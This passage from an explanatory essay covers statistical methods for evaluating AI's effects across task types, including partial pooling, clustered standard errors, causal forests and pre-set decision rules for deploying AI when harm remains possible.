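SE is the standard error of the estimate for a task type, and τ is the standard deviation of the true effects across types. The table shows the results for the estimates of +20 and −20, assuming a common mean of 0 and a τ of 15. The intervals don't include uncertainty about the mean or τ.

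| Own estimate | Standard error | Weight on own data | Partially pooled estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +20 | 5 | 225/250 = 0.90 | +18 | 8.7 to 27.3 |
| −20 | 10 | 225/325 = 0.69 | −13.8 | −30.2 to +2.5 |

For the task type where AI appears to do harm, the estimated harm shrinks by almost a third because that estimate is noisier. Its interval now includes zero, but under the model there is still a 95% chance that AI does harm on these tasks.

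Gelman and colleagues argue that partial pooling often removes the need for corrections, because it already pulls extreme results from small samples towards the rest. Partial pooling also clarifies the disagreement over whether to trust subgroup results. Peto suggests that doctors should usually apply a trial's overall result to every group and give little weight to each group's own result. Partial pooling does the same when τ, the variation in true effects between groups, is close to zero, as it surely is when patients are grouped by astrological sign. AI's effects appear to vary much more between task types, so each type's own data should count for more.

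But the results depend heavily on τ. If it were 5 instead of 15, the estimates would shrink to +10 and −4. Researchers estimate τ by comparing the spread of the results with the spread that chance alone would produce, which requires more than a handful of task types. Hong and colleagues fitted their model to only five laboratory tasks, which was a weakness.

Small samples can mislead partial pooling, as they do Neyman allocation. If an AI system answers all 20 questions of one type correctly, the estimated standard error is zero, so that type's own data get a weight of 1. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) warns against the usual error bars for tests with fewer than a few hundred questions, and most task types have fewer than that when taken separately. One solution is to model the number of right answers directly, so that 20 out of 20 counts as less certain than 200 out of 200. *Statistical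 Uncertainty Quantification for Aggregate Performance Metrics in Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2025) illustrates this approach.

### When pooling hides a dangerous type

Partial pooling usually assumes that the true effects follow a bell curve around the common mean. A type on which AI fails for a special reason may lie far outside that curve. Suppose AI's effects on most types cluster around a mean of +5 with a standard deviation (τ) of 5, but the estimate for emergencies is −30 with a standard error of 10. The weight on the emergency data is 25/125 = 0.2, so the partially pooled estimate is 0.2 × (−30) + 0.8 × 5 = −2. Pooling has shrunk an estimated loss of 30 points to 2, and the new 95% interval, from −10.8 to +6.8, excludes the original estimate of −30.

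Pooling changes the estimates for the rarest task types most, because those estimates are the noisiest. AI may also do worst on those types. *Prediction-Powered Smoothing and Validation for Disaggregated AI Evaluation* (Kawano, Li and Parker, 2026) analysed people's satisfaction with chatbots' replies in 63 combinations of model and conversation type. The combinations with the least data also had the lowest satisfaction.

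Kawano and colleagues also show a better way to pool estimates across task types. They estimated the accuracy of Microsoft's model phi-4 on 34 types of task from about 27 graded questions each. Pulling every type's estimate towards a common mean barely helped. They reduced the typical error from 8.2 to 5.9 points by using data on how many earlier models had answered each question correctly and pooling most strongly between related types. About 95% of the intervals contained the true accuracy, but that figure is an average over the 34 types, so the intervals could still be unreliable for an unusual type.

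For emergencies, evaluators could pool their estimate towards a prediction from tests of the AI alone. If those tests suggested a loss of 20 points, the pooled estimate would be 0.2 × (−30) + 0.8 × (−20) = −22 instead of −2.

A report should give each type's own estimate and its partially pooled estimate, along with the number of tasks, the common mean and τ. The partially pooled estimates are better for ranking types or planning where to use AI. But if a type's own estimate falls outside its partially pooled interval, as it does for emergencies, the type may be too different from the others to pool with them. Evaluators should then collect more data on that type before relying on its partially pooled estimate.

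### Treating tasks as a sample

All these methods need correct standard errors, but studies often calculate them as if the tasks tested were the only ones that mattered. In 1973, the psychologist Herbert Clark criticised this mistake in language experiments. Researchers would test many people on a few dozen words, then draw conclusions about words in general. They treated the people as a sample from a larger population, but not the words, even though another set of words might have given a different result.

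Trials of AI have the same problem. In the consultants' experiment, 373 people did one brand case. Testing ten times as many people would have given a more precise estimate of AI's effect on that case, but wouldn't have shown how the effect varies between cases. Suppose AI's effect varies with a standard deviation of 15 points between tasks of the same type. If a trial uses four of those tasks, its estimate of the average effect for the type has a standard error of at least 15/√4 = 7.5 points, however many people take part. A trial that uses only one task can't estimate the variation between tasks. With enough tasks, researchers can fit a model with *random effects* for both people and tasks, which allows each person and each task to differ from the average.

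Repeated runs of a model have the same limit. Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, divide the uncertainty in an AI agent's average score into two parts:

variance of the average = (variance between tasks + variance between runs / runs per task) / number of tasks.

Suppose the agent's chance of success on a task is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 100%. The variance between tasks is then 1/12, and the average variance between runs of the same task is 1/6. The table shows three ways to use 400 runs.

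| Tasks | Runs per task | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 20 | 6.8 points |
| 100 | 4 | 3.5 points |
| 400 | 1 | 2.5 points |

Treating the 400 runs on 20 tasks as independent would give a standard error of 2.5 points, when it should be 6.8. Even unlimited runs on those 20 tasks would reduce the correct figure only to 6.5. Extra runs still help show how consistently the agent performs a particular task.

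Questions can also come in related groups, such as several about the same passage of text. *Clustered standard errors* allow for this by adding a term for every pair of questions in the same group:

clustered variance = usual variance + (1/n²) × Σ (sᵢ − s̄)(sⱼ − s̄),

where n is the number of questions, sᵢ and sⱼ are the scores on two different questions in one group, and s̄ is the average score. If a model tends to get related questions all right or all wrong, most of these products are positive and the standard error grows.

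*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) applied this to Anthropic's models on a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages. Grouping the questions by passage raised the estimated standard error from 0.44 to 1.34 points, so the test was only about as informative as 1,000 unrelated questions. On a set of maths problems in several languages, grouping each problem with its translations raised the estimate from 0.86 to 1.62 points.

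When two models answer the same questions, Miller also recommends comparing their scores question by question. The same questions tend to be hard for different models, so the differences between their scores vary less than the scores themselves. The same method can compare two versions of an assistant on each task type. *evalci* (2026), a free software library, calculates clustered and paired standard errors and corrects for multiple tests.

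### Searching for task types with a causal forest

Sometimes researchers have data on many features of each task but don't know which ones influence AI's effect. A *causal forest* is a machine-learning method that searches for combinations of features that predict a larger or smaller effect. It builds many decision trees, each from a random part of the data. Each tree repeatedly splits the tasks into two groups, for example by length or subject, using the splits that make AI's effect differ most between the groups. The forest then combines the trees to estimate the effect for any combination of features.

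To avoid mistaking noise for real differences, causal forests usually use one half of each tree's data to choose the splits and the other half to estimate the effects. All the results from one task should stay in the same half, or the estimates won't be independent of the choice of splits.

A causal forest needs a lot of data. Detecting a fall in success from 50% to 30% takes about 190 tasks per group, so a study with ten groups and only half its data available for estimation would need about 190 × 10 × 2 = 3,800 tasks. This is only a rough guide, because a forest shares information between trees, but METR's trial of 246 programming tasks was far too small. Company logs or large benchmarks are better suited to the method, though with logs the analysis must also account for how people chose when to use AI.

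A forest can find patterns only in recorded features, so it would have missed the chest drains unless the data included them. Schandelmaier and colleagues note that their checklist may not cover everything that matters in such a search. Researchers can also check the forest by ranking new tasks by predicted effect, then comparing AI's measured effect on the top and bottom quarters. If those effects are similar, the differences it predicted are probably noise.

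### Deciding when harm is still possible

For many task types, the data will fit both a benefit and serious harm. Managers therefore need a rule for such cases, and should choose it before seeing the results. They can start by setting the largest loss they would accept on each type, such as 10 points for routine questions and 2 for emergencies. The rule could then be:

1. If the whole 95% interval is below zero, don't use AI on that type.
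2. If the interval includes a loss larger than the limit, don't use AI on that type until more data rule out such a loss.
3. Otherwise, allow it.

Suppose the estimate for a type of routine question is +2 points with a standard error of 8. The interval runs from −13.7 to +17.7, so the second rule applies even though the best estimate is a small gain. Reporting only "no significant effect" would hide the possible loss. If the estimate stayed at +2, about 70% more data would bring the lower end of the interval above −10. When a task type has both a separate estimate and a partially pooled one, the rule should use whichever interval includes the larger possible loss.

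If AI's true loss on a task type is at least as large as the limit, this rule has at most a 2.5% chance of wrongly allowing AI for that type. When samples are small, the rule will also keep AI away from some tasks where it would help, just as the men-only approval kept aspirin from women. That tradeoff is worth accepting for emergencies. For tasks where mistakes are minor and easy to correct, managers can reasonably act on the best estimate and keep collecting results.

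In a misuse trial, the worst outcomes are at the upper end of the interval, because the danger is that AI makes people more successful. Suppose a developer decides in advance to keep its safeguards unless a trial rules out a doubling of novices' success. The eight-week laboratory trial does not rule this out, because its interval extends to 2.62 times the internet group's success rate.
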